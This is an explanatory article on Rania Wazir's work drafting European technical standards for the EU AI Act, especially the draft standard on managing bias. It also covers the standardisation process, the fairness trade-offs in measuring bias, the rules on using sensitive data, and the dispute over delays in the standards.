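# Rania Wazir and the European standards for the EU AI Act

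## What the AI Act's standards are for, and Wazir's part in drafting them

Rania Wazir is a mathematician and data scientist who helps draft the technical standards for the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. She co-founded leiwand.ai, a Vienna company that helps organisations build and use AI responsibly, and is its chief technology officer. She is also an Austrian delegate to JTC 21, the joint committee on AI of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, where she works on transparency, bias and the evaluation of systems that process language. She has served as project editor for two international standards that JTC 21 shares, maintaining the drafts and proposing how to resolve other experts' comments. She has also contributed to the European draft on managing bias.

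### From a general law to a checkable text

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are used for purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring, where a failure could seriously harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties are broad. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but the Act does not specify which level is appropriate for software that sorts job applications, or how to measure it. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request to turn legal requirements into steps a company can carry out and an inspector can check.

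The Commission formally orders such standards through a standardisation request. CEN and CENELEC received the first one for AI in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. Two years later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) adapted the request to the final law and set a new deadline because the work had fallen behind. The new decision formally repeals the old one, though CEN and CENELEC call it an amendment, for instance in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The difference matters little, since the Commission kept the same list of subjects. Wazir's slides of March 2026 still give the older decision's number, C(2023) 3215.

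JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC, it has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries in five working groups. One group handles strategy and another cybersecurity. The group on operational aspects covers risk and quality management, the group on engineering covers bias and datasets, and the group on foundational and societal aspects covers transparency and human oversight. Experts join through their country's national standards body, which for Wazir is Austrian Standards. Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and monitor whether the drafts fit the law, but do not write them.

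The experts argue a good deal over verbs, because changing one can decide whether a company has to run a certain test before it can claim to follow the standard. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" only a permission. Every harmonised standard also needs an Annex Z, which maps its clauses to the articles of the AI Act they are meant to satisfy. If a standard covers only part of an article, the drafters have to list what is missing there. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping.

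The national standards bodies then consider the draft, first in a public enquiry and later in a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, including several outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. The best example of this process so far is EN 18286, the standard on quality management. According to Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the countries had twelve weeks from 30 October 2025 to vote and comment on the draft, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment without a vote. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), whose secretariat is run by the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that the draft failed on both thresholds, the number of members in favour and the share weighted by population, and received 1,288 comments. The project editor prepared answers,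 and the committee scheduled five days in London in March for the contested comments. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and by July the Luxembourg government's standards portal listed EN 18286 as published (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026).

A published standard has an effect under the AI Act only after the European Commission finds that it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. EN 18286 is still labelled "Not Harmonized" in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry that records the June vote. Once a standard is cited, authorities must presume that whoever follows it meets the requirements it covers. In the Commission's words, this presumption of conformity "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to the authorities, who would have to show that a system falls short. Companies must still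 comply with the Act, and the presumption does not extend to any requirement that the standard leaves out.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider, the AI Act's term for whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market, may prove compliance in another way. But it then has to defend its own method line by line, as Bisconti and Galisai put it, before assessors who have little to compare it with. A large company may be able to do that. Wazir argues in her fellowship reports that small companies often lack the resources to find suitable methods through their own research. For them, the standard may be the only practical option.

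### The ten subjects and Wazir's chart

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. At a conference of the Vienna Chamber of Labour on 19 March 2026, Wazir showed a chart that matches each subject with the standards being prepared for it (*AI Act Readiness*, 2026). She used short names for the standards. The numbers added here come from ETUC and Portail Qualité, and two of them, for metrics and robustness, are inferred from the standards' titles. The prefix prEN marks a draft European standard.

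| Subject of the request | Article of the AI Act | Standards on Wazir's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Risk management (prEN 18228) |
| Data and data governance | 10 | Bias (prEN 18283); datasets (prEN 18284) |
| Record-keeping through logging | 12 | Trustworthiness framework, part 1 (prEN 18229-1); logging (ISO/IEC 24970) |
| Transparency for users | 13 | Trustworthiness framework, part 1; transparency taxonomy (ISO/IEC 12792) |
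| Human oversight | 14 | Trustworthiness framework, part 1 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | Trustworthiness framework, part 2 (prEN 18229-2); metrics (probably ISO/IEC 4213); language systems (ISO/IEC 23282); computer vision (prEN 18281); bias (prEN 18283) |
| Robustness | 15(4) | Trustworthiness framework, part 2; robustness (probably the ISO/IEC 24029 series) |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) |
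| Quality management | 17 | Quality management system (EN 18286) |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) |

That makes fourteen standards, five of them from the international organisations ISO and IEC. Article 11, on technical documentation, has no row in the chart because the Commission wants the other standards to cover it, especially the one on quality management. The chart is also slightly out of date. In March the trustworthiness framework had two parts, but by July Portail Qualité listed three, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight. Its list of the committee's major standards no longer included a part on accuracy and robustness.

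Bias is the only subject-specific standard that Wazir put in two places, under data governance and again under accuracy. She doesn't explain why on her slide, but the reason is probably the Commission's definition of accuracy. In its request, the Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure. By this definition, a recruitment tool that is good at ranking men but bad at ranking women has an accuracy problem, even if its average score looks fine. Bias can come from the data or from the choices of the people who design an algorithm.

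### How Wazir came to standards, and what she does there

Wazir has mathematics degrees from Stanford and Brown, and began working in data science to bring its tools to NGOs. According to a short biography, IMA's *Rania Wazir*, she coordinated a "data4good" initiative and has monitored social media for Amnesty International Italy since 2018. In a podcast interview with MOSTLY AI, a company that makes synthetic data, she recalled being bothered that she and her colleagues on such projects meant well but could not tell whether their product worked, let alone whether it did any good. This led her to look for best practices and for specifications to test AI products against.

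Wazir then led a consortium that investigated biased algorithms for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. She went on to become technical lead of fAIr by design, a publicly funded Austrian project on building fairness into AI systems from the first planning stage. Winnovation, a firm founded by her future co-founder, led the project, and Wazir's company grew out of it.

Wazir holds several roles in standardisation at once. In *EU AI Act and Standards*, her slides for a July 2024 workshop, Wazir (2024) listed herself as project editor of two standards, ISO/IEC 12792 and ISO/IEC 23282, and as a participant in Austrian, European and international committees. Both standards are international projects, though they also appear on a chart of European standards.

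A set of agreements links the European and international standards organisations. The best known is the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO. Under these agreements, European standards can refer to an international standard or adopt it whole, and the two sides can develop a text in parallel. But the Commission says that a harmonised standard should not rest on an international one unless the international standard is compatible with the purpose and approach of the AI Act. This condition is hard to meet because international AI standards mostly help organisations protect their own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to the people a system affects. The Commission's Joint Research Centre set out this difference in a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. This difference is why JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 from scratch, although an international standard for managing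 AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. The European bodies also put ISO/IEC 42001 out to enquiry for adoption, but with no plan to harmonise it under the Act.

ISO published ISO/IEC 12792, Wazir's transparency taxonomy, in November 2025 (ISO, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, 2025). It became a European standard the same month (iTeh Standards, *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025*, 2025). Such a taxonomy is an ordered list of what can be disclosed about an AI system, and it explains which items matter to whom. While the work was under way, Wazir gave MOSTLY AI some examples: what the system is supposed to do, what function its developers optimised, how they tested it and how they chose the test criteria. She did not think everyone needs all of this. In her view, details about a dataset should go to the developer or an auditor, while a consumer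 mainly needs to know that somebody audited the system.

It is less certain how much legal weight the taxonomy will carry. Wazir describes it as support for the transparency part of the request. The JRC thought it could be a solid foundation if it covered the risks to individuals and society, but expected a further standard to set concrete requirements. It also pointed out that documents containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. So the duties will probably come from the transparency part of the trustworthiness framework, which will use 12792 as its vocabulary.

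Her other project, ISO/IEC 23282, is still a draft. It concerns natural language processing, the branch of AI that analyses or generates human language, and describes how to choose an evaluation method for such a system, apply it and interpret the result. It gives guidance but also sets requirements, for example on how to implement the metrics. An international working group shares the text with JTC 21's engineering group, so it is both a draft international standard and a draft European one. DIN, the German standards body, opened it to public comment from 4 September to 4 November 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Wazir says the standard supports accuracy, one of the subjects in the request. The JRC gave it a supporting role. It said that standards for particular kinds of system can help with some applications, but that providers first need general requirements that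 apply to all of them.

Wazir also mentions attending plenaries, the meetings of the full committee, as head of delegation. This role is broader than that of an editor, who works on one text. National delegations represent their country's position and hold its right to vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2024). Under CEN's rules for joint committees, each country has one vote and a simple majority decides, so Austria's vote there counts as much as Germany's.

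Wazir described her part in drafting the standards in a report for StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme that has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts. StandICT.eu's page *Rania Wazir* lists three fellowships: one on evaluating language systems, one on data quality and bias, and one on "standardising bias management" for the AI Act.

The last of these funded her work on prEN 18283, where her role is smaller than in the two ISO/IEC projects. She calls it a "contribution to the development" of the standard and does not claim to lead the project. DIN's German project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), names JTC 21's engineering group as the responsible committee but does not name a project editor. Working drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which passages are hers. DIN lists an English version of the draft with the edition date November 2026, which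 suggests that the text has reached public enquiry or is about to.

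## Can the management of bias be standardised?

In her interview with MOSTLY AI, Wazir distinguished between transparency, explainability and fairness, which people often confuse. Transparency, the subject of her taxonomy, means disclosing how the whole system was developed and the setting in which it will be used. Explainability concerns a single outcome. If software turns down a loan application, an explanation would give the factors behind that decision and how the software combined them. In her analogy with a principle of physics, transparency would cover the experiments and background research that led someone to propose the principle, and explainability would cover the formula and the steps from it to a given conclusion. She admitted that the line is hard to draw and that some explainability experts would disagree with where she draws it.

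Fairness requires more than transparency. A developer can disclose that they found bias in the data and left it there because other things mattered more. "That's transparent, but you're not being fair," Wazir said. To be fair, the developer has to fix something, and so needs an idea of what needs fixing. Wazir expects people to disagree about that, because what is fair for one person will not be fair for another.

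She still thinks much of the work can follow a common method. In fAIr by design, the research project that led to her company, the partners worked on four cases, in fields including health, transport and public radio. Each time they had to ask what fairness meant for that product, but some steps were the same in every case: find out who will use the system and whom it will affect, disclose the decisions and the reasons for them, and test at certain stages. The right test depends on the technology and the application, but some test is always needed at those stages. An outsider can then check whether a company kept to its own definition of fairness. These common steps are probably the best argument for standardising the management of bias, since a committee can agree on them without agreeing on what is fair.

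But testing can also mislead. When ChatGPT was still new, Wazir warned that developers who fine-tune a large language model to remove a bias they have measured may only hide it from the measurement. She cited *Lipstick on a Pig*, a paper on word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. Embeddings completed analogies in sexist ways, matching men with doctors and women with nurses, and researchers had devised corrections. *Lipstick on a Pig* showed that the discriminatory associations were still there, in forms the analogy test could not detect. Wazir thought developers were repeating this mistake on a larger scale. If she is right, a standard that required a good score on one fixed bias test would reward fine-tuning that only hides the bias.

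### The study for the Fundamental Rights Agency

Wazir had tested algorithms for bias herself, in the research behind *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). FRA designed the research, her consortium of data scientists and lawyers carried it out, and FRA then did further analysis and wrote the report. A Dutch scandal had already shown the harm that biased algorithms can do. Algorithms used by the tax authorities had wrongly labelled around 26,000 parents, many of them from immigrant families, as having committed benefit fraud. But there was little technical evidence on how such bias arises.

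For the first test, the consortium built a simplified, fully automated simulation of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen and the police send patrols there. The patrols find more crime in those places because they are looking there, and their records become the data for the next forecast. A small error at the start can grow with each round, which FRA calls a runaway feedback loop. Some neighbourhoods end up with more patrols than their true crime rate warrants, and others with too few.

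Three factors contributed to these loops. Victims report crime at low and uneven rates. Some crimes are easier to detect than others. People report a stolen car to claim the insurance, for example, while fraud often stays hidden. And machine learning tends to give too much weight to small differences in its training data, so the loop formed faster in models that didn't limit this effect. Leiwand.ai's article on the study, also called *Bias in Algorithms*, lists technical remedies such as regularisation, which reduces the effect. It also recommends getting more people to report crime and teaching the police about the limits of the forecasts. A simulation like this can show how a loop forms, but it can't measure how often loops occur in real policing.

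For the second test, the consortium developed several algorithms for detecting offensive speech in English, German and Italian. It trained them on real datasets, in some cases starting from existing language models. It then gave them invented sentences in which only the name of a group changed, such as "I hate" followed by different ethnic groups, and compared the predictions. The English models often flagged harmless sentences that contained words such as "Muslim", "gay" or "Jew". In German, "foreigner" and "Roma" had a similar effect. The Italian models rated the feminine word for a Muslim more negatively than the masculine one. FRA traced much of this to the training data, where these words appeared so often in hateful posts that the models treated the words themselves as a sign of hatred.

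These models are old, and current ones may handle the same sentences better. The method is still useful because changing one word at a time can reveal bias even when nobody can inspect the model. The results also varied with the language and with the ready-made model used as a base, so a company could inherit a bias from a supplier without knowing it.

FRA also distinguished bias from discrimination, as a standard on bias must. A music app may choose songs differently for men and women, but this probably does not disadvantage anyone. An age limit can be lawful for a job that requires physical fitness. But software that isn't given a person's ethnicity can still discriminate through a proxy, a seemingly neutral fact, such as a name or neighbourhood, that is closely linked to ethnicity.

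### What the two drafts cover

Article 10 of the AI Act turns some of these lessons into duties. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for bias and take measures to correct it. This covers bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The Commission's standardisation request, as quoted in *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025), also mentions proxy discrimination. These duties do not apply yet, because amendments of July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

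Two draft standards each cover part of this subject. The one on datasets, prEN 18284, covers how to design, collect and prepare data. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence – Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it also defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Goodman's *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box* (2023) gives an example of what can go wrong without such checks. Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained software to detect COVID-19 in adults using data from children who did not have the disease, so the software learned to recognise children instead of the disease.

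But data can be complete and correct and still carry bias. An accurate record of a company's past hiring also records the preferences of the people who did the hiring. The draft Wazir contributed to, prEN 18283, addresses such bias. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* gives its scope as the assessment and treatment of bias, meaning finding and measuring it and then doing something about it. The draft covers bias from "algorithm design choices" as well as bias in the data, so it goes beyond Article 10, which is about datasets. In the policing simulation, the way the algorithm handled the data made the loop worse, which suggests why this wider scope is sensible.

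The scope is harder to interpret where it includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". This makes sense to an engineer, because every useful model treats some people differently from others, and somebody has to decide which differences are mistakes. But the wording doesn't mention the people affected by the system. If a company specifies that its recruitment tool must treat men and women alike but doesn't mention older applicants, the standard, read narrowly, would not cover age bias. The Act's duty does not depend on the company's specification, so this reading would leave part of Article 10 uncovered. However, the scope says "includes" and adds "in the context of the AI Act", so the drafters may well intend a wider reading.

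StandICT.eu and DIN publish the draft's scope but not its clauses, which leaves unclear whether it prescribes particular measures or sets limits. In her report for StandICT.eu, Wazir calls the draft "one of the first standards to provide detailed requirements" for detecting and managing bias. JTC 21 had already approved two weaker documents, a technical report on data quality and a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, but Davis and Schmidt find that both avoid the question of what bias is and how to reduce it properly.

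### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Testing whether a hiring tool disadvantages ethnic minorities usually requires knowing which applicants belong to one. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, except on limited grounds. Sex and age are not among these categories, so testing for gender bias is legally easier than testing for ethnic bias.

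The AI Act originally made an exception in Article 10(5) for providers of high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing it with a broader Article 4a, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Wazir mentioned this change in her slides of March 2026, in a line linking Article 4a to Article 9 of the GDPR, but she gave no opinion on it there.

The wording was still in dispute at the time. The Commission wanted to allow the processing where it was necessary. In January the EU's data protection bodies had recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" test, as the National Law Review reported. The Council and Parliament put this stricter test into the final text, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

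The final version of Article 4a, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets six conditions. A provider may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must limit re-use of the sensitive data and protect them, for example by pseudonymisation. It must control and document who has access, and must not share the data with other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and record why it needed them. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI, may now also use sensitive data under these conditions, but Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which is the feedback loop from the policing simulation.

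Some of these conditions may be awkward in practice. FRA wanted companies to assess their systems before deployment and regularly afterwards. A provider that has deleted its sensitive data would have to collect them again for the next test, and justify the collection again. The ban on access by other parties could also make it harder to bring in an outside testing firm, unless the firm counts as acting for the provider. Goodman asked in 2023 whether synthetic data could fill the gaps in a dataset. Article 4a requires each provider to answer this question for its own case but provides no method. A standard could help a great deal by describing how to tell when synthetic data are good enough.

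### A hiring tool that is fair by one measure only

Measurement can settle only some questions about bias, as an invented example shows. A hiring tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups and never selects an unqualified one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 24 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
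| Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 24% |

Qualified people have the same chance of being selected in both groups, yet applicants from group A are selected much more often. If a tool selects only qualified people, its selection rate for a group is the share of applicants who are qualified times the share of qualified applicants it selects. That is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for group A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for group B. As long as the groups differ in the share of applicants who are qualified, treating qualified people equally produces unequal selection rates.

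The company could insist on equal rates and give each group 32 of the 64 places. But group B has only 30 qualified applicants, so at least two unqualified people would get in. Every qualified applicant from group B could then succeed, while the chance for qualified applicants from group A would fall from 80% to 64%.

Real tools also make mistakes, which creates another conflict. Suppose the tool still selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, but now also 20% of the unqualified ones, so its error rates are the same for both groups. It selects 50 people from group A, of whom 40 (80%) are qualified, and 38 from group B, of whom only 24 (63%) are qualified. Its selections from group B are therefore less reliable for an employer. Goodman describes this conflict for a tool that diagnoses COVID-19. Equal false positive rates and equally reliable positive results are both reasonable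 aims, but an imperfect tool can't achieve both if the disease is more common in one group.

A standard can require the company to calculate all these figures and justify the one it gives priority to. Choosing which figure should count as the measure of fairness is a value judgement, and it depends partly on facts outside the table. If "qualified" means holding a licence that the law requires for the job, there is a good case for comparing only qualified applicants. If it means that past managers gave high marks to similar people, and those managers favoured group A, then the two 80% figures are weak evidence of fairness.

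According to FRA, EU law also has no generally accepted threshold for how large a statistical gap must be before a court presumes discrimination. A rule that disadvantaged 85% or 90% of an ethnic group would clearly be enough. Below that, courts have to look at the individual case.

### Who should make the choice?

Critics argue that a standards committee should not make this choice. Goodman compares AI with toys. EU law specifies how much of a hazardous chemical may pass from a toy to a child, and the harmonised standard provides the technical means of staying below that limit. The Commission cites maximum exposure to a hazard as an example of a political decision that lawmakers must not delegate. The AI Act contains no such limit for bias, so either the committee or the company has to set one.

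Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubts that the committee has the expertise, let alone the mandate. She interviewed a small number of people involved in the work and concluded that JTC 21 was avoiding questions of human rights law. Both she and Goodman wrote before the Act was final, but their objection still applies. Davis and Schmidt see a dilemma. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to decide the questions itself, but it may wait forever for the interested parties to agree, because even the technical methods for reducing bias are unsettled. They do think the European committee has one advantage over international bodies, which is that it can refer to a common body of fundamental rights law.

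Judging from her reports for StandICT.eu, which speak of "more systematic approaches" to data governance and bias risk management, Wazir's answer seems to be a standard about procedure. Such a standard deals fairly well with the worry about expertise, because engineers and statisticians are qualified to say how to measure a gap between groups, how much data this takes and when to repeat the measurement. They would still need advice on which groups to examine and whom to consult. These are partly political questions, though discrimination law offers some guidance on the first.

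It does much less for legitimacy. If the committee doesn't choose between the measures in the hiring example, the company must, and it has no public mandate either and has a product to sell. As Wazir told MOSTLY AI, the Act mostly requires self-assessment, so in many cases no outsider will review the company's reasons before the product is on the market. If the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, the company will also have the presumption of conformity. It could then find a gap of 16 percentage points, write a weak justification and still be in a good legal position. How weak the justification could be depends on what the standard requires after the measurement. If the standard only required documentation, the developer Wazir describes, who discloses a bias but doesn't correct it, would satisfy it.

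That makes the rules on treating bias the most important part of prEN 18283. Wazir's claim in the StandICT.eu report that consumers can "be protected from discrimination" therefore seems too strong for a procedure alone. Still, the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements of the AI Act, and a rejected applicant can go to court under discrimination law. Courts have the mandate that the committee lacks, but at present they often don't have the relevant statistics. FRA explains that statistics can help an applicant establish a presumption of discrimination, after which the other side has to justify itself. The records that a standard requires a company to keep could provide those statistics, if the applicant or an equality body can obtain them.

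The critics would rather involve public authorities earlier. Goodman proposes regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which shared conventions could develop. Galvagna suggests that the Commission write its own specifications, or that a public benchmarking institute address the questions JTC 21 leaves open. Either would make the choice more legitimate, but someone would still have to decide whether the hiring tool should select the same share of each group or give qualified applicants from each group the same chance.

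## Why the standards are late, and the dispute over speeding them up

In December 2026 the bias standard is still a draft, three and a half years after the Commission asked for it. Nearly all the other AI Act standards are late too. The standards were due in August 2025, according to Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, a Euronews report of April 2025. Meeting that deadline would have given companies about a year to prepare for the duties for high-risk systems, which were originally set to apply from August 2026.

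By April 2025 CEN and CENELEC knew they would miss the deadline, and they told Euronews that the work would "extend into 2026". They expected the first drafts later in 2025, and each draft would then need editing, an assessment by the Commission, a consultation and votes. An official at the Dutch data protection authority, which will supervise part of the Act in the Netherlands, had warned in December 2024 that time was starting to run out. In June 2025 the Commission amended its request and gave the committee more time.

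### Where the time went

The delay stems partly from the European Commission's request, which came fifteen months before the final Act entered into force. The bias project started only after the Act was in force. One DIN entry gives the start date as 21 August 2024 and another as 5 November 2024, though the later date may be when the German committee took up the project. Either way, the experts had at most a year to write a standard on a subject where even the basic methods were in dispute.

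The experts also found it hard to agree, even on foundational questions about the Act's requirements and their scope, according to the Irish Computer Society's *Harmonised Standards for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). At the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Commission's representatives instead blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, ETUC reported.

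There is some evidence for both. The risk management group had to work through more than 400 reconsideration requests, in which experts contest how an editor handled a comment, so its problem seems to be agreement. The group writing the dataset standard, the companion to the bias standard, was short of material and still appealing for contributions in December 2025. The two problems need different remedies, because more experts would help with the writing but probably make agreement harder.

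The Commission's own checks also took time. It reviewed the cybersecurity draft in late 2025 and asked for so many improvements that the drafters began what ETUC calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". It also decided to assess every requested standard before the public enquiry, which should catch legal defects while they are still easy to fix but adds a step. The first part of the trustworthiness framework, for example, was due to enter its enquiry on 23 January 2026. In February, ETUC reported that the committee had sent the text to the Commission and that the enquiry had not started.

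In November 2025 the transparency taxonomy Wazir edited was ready for publication but had "suffered important administrative delays", according to ETUC. ISO published it later that month.

### The measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the work of all the committees, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects that the Commission had not requested. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the working groups have dealt with the comments.

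The boards went further at their meeting of 14 to 16 October. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The boards also decided that a draft with a positive vote in the public enquiry could be published without a formal vote. They hoped these steps would make the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

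Neither CEN-CENELEC nor ETUC names the six drafts, but the bias standard was very likely one of them. Wazir's chart lists nine standards that JTC 21 was writing itself. One of these, on quality management, was about to enter its enquiry, which leaves eight that could be among the six. The bias project was further behind than most, as its experts did not expect even a working draft before December.

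Leaders of several of the AI standards objected in a letter, which MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported on 23 October. They argued that handing the drafts to a selected group broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, and they asked for the consensus process to be reinstated. MLex does not name the signatories in its summary, and there is no public evidence that Wazir was one of them.

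CEN and CENELEC defended the decision the same day, as MLex reported in *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had to balance timely delivery against inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. They added that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, which would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The committee's chair then drew up an implementation plan with the group convenors and project leaders. ETUC says the plan took the experts' concerns into account.

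The project leaders had good reason to worry about who writes the full text. Experts usually argue over a draft while it is being written. If a small group finishes the draft first, everyone else has to argue for changes against a deadline, and the group's choices stand unless the others get them changed. For the bias standard, those choices could include what a company must do after it finds a bias.

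The bias draft got more discussion than seemed likely after the October decision. Experts reviewed it and the dataset draft in depth at a three-day workshop in Delft in early January 2026. A working draft went out for a five-week consultation in March, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, and ETUC used the consultation to propose more guidance on mitigating bias. It isn't public whether the small drafting group wrote the working draft, or whether the committee accepted ETUC's proposals.

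The decision about the formal vote is harder to defend. If the enquiry vote is positive and the formal vote is skipped, the committee will deal with the comments only in the next version of the standard. A country that broadly likes a draft but has found a serious mistake in it must then either vote yes and let the mistake into the published standard, or vote no and help to delay the whole text. Some countries may vote no just to have their comments dealt with, and every such vote makes it less likely that the formal vote can be skipped.

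In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, sees a tension between moving quickly and producing standards that are technically sound and widely supported. He also stresses the scale of the work, and describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the standards community has seen. That scale makes the boards' impatience easier to understand, because hundreds of people cannot quickly settle the wording of a dozen texts, especially when the texts refer to one another.

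The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had opened an inquiry in the summer of 2025, before the boards took these decisions, into how the Commission ensures that the AI standards are developed in a transparent, inclusive and accountable way. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. But she shared part of the critics' concern and asked for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

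### What happened to the first draft

The quality management standard was the first test of the new arrangements. On 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began, the working group unanimously agreed on the standard's text. The enquiry opened seven weeks after the due date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026), and the national standards bodies then rejected the draft.

Both sides of the dispute could cite this result. It supports the boards by showing that the enquiry is a real check that a small drafting group cannot get around. But if a text with unanimous support in its working group can fail, a text with narrower support is probably more likely to fail. The boards' plan saves the most time when the enquiry vote is positive, so the result, if anything, weakens the boards' case more than the project leaders'.

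The shortcut did not apply because the vote was negative. The revised text was approved in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said "This standard changes everything" when the standard came out in July.

EN 18286 gained legal effect in the autumn as the AI Act's first harmonised standard. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which applies from 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The "Not Harmonized" label in the iTeh catalogue is therefore out of date.

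EN 18286 gives a company the presumption of conformity only for Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its work. For Article 10, the company must still find its own way to show that it has properly examined its data for bias.

### How far behind is the bias standard?

The bias draft is roughly a year behind the one on quality management.

| Step | Quality management (EN 18286) | Managing bias (prEN 18283) |
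|---|---|---|
| Text among the experts | Unanimous agreement on 14 October 2025 | Working draft in March 2026 |
| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Draft dated November 2026 |
| Meeting on contested comments | 2 to 6 March 2026 | Still to come |
| Formal vote | Closed 11 June 2026 | Needed only if the enquiry vote is negative |
| Publication | July 2026 | Still to come |
| Citation in the Official Journal | October 2026 | Still to come |

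In February 2026 the working group aimed to send the bias draft to the Commission by 15 June for the check before the enquiry. DIN lists the draft with an edition date five months later. The Commission's check may account for much of the gap, or the group may have missed its target.

The quality management standard gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps could take. Its citation took effect 50 weeks after the enquiry opened. If the enquiry on the bias standard opened in mid-November 2026 and everything took equally long, its citation would follow in late October or early November 2027. A positive vote could shorten this considerably, because the boards' shortcut would save most of the 20 weeks that passed between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote for quality management. The citation could then come in early summer 2027.

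This is only one precedent, and the bias standard may be a harder case. Its experts disagree more deeply about the questions they have to settle than about how a company should organise its paperwork, and the Commission might again ask for changes. Even on the fast route, the standard will miss the boards' target of late 2026.

### The law moves instead

The October measures could not have saved the original timetable. The boards were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, but the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August. Unless the law changed, companies would have been under the duties for months before they had the standards, even if everything had gone to plan.

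On 19 November 2025, while JTC 21 was meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission proposed changing the law through the Digital Omnibus, which would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. This would have spared companies from complying without guidance, but they could not have known in advance when the duties would begin. It would also have given people who disliked the duties, possibly including some committee members, a reason to let the standards run late.

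Parliament and Council settled on fixed dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, puts this delay at sixteen months. AI in products already covered by EU safety law follows on 2 August 2028. The European Union adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026 and published it in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original date for the annex uses.

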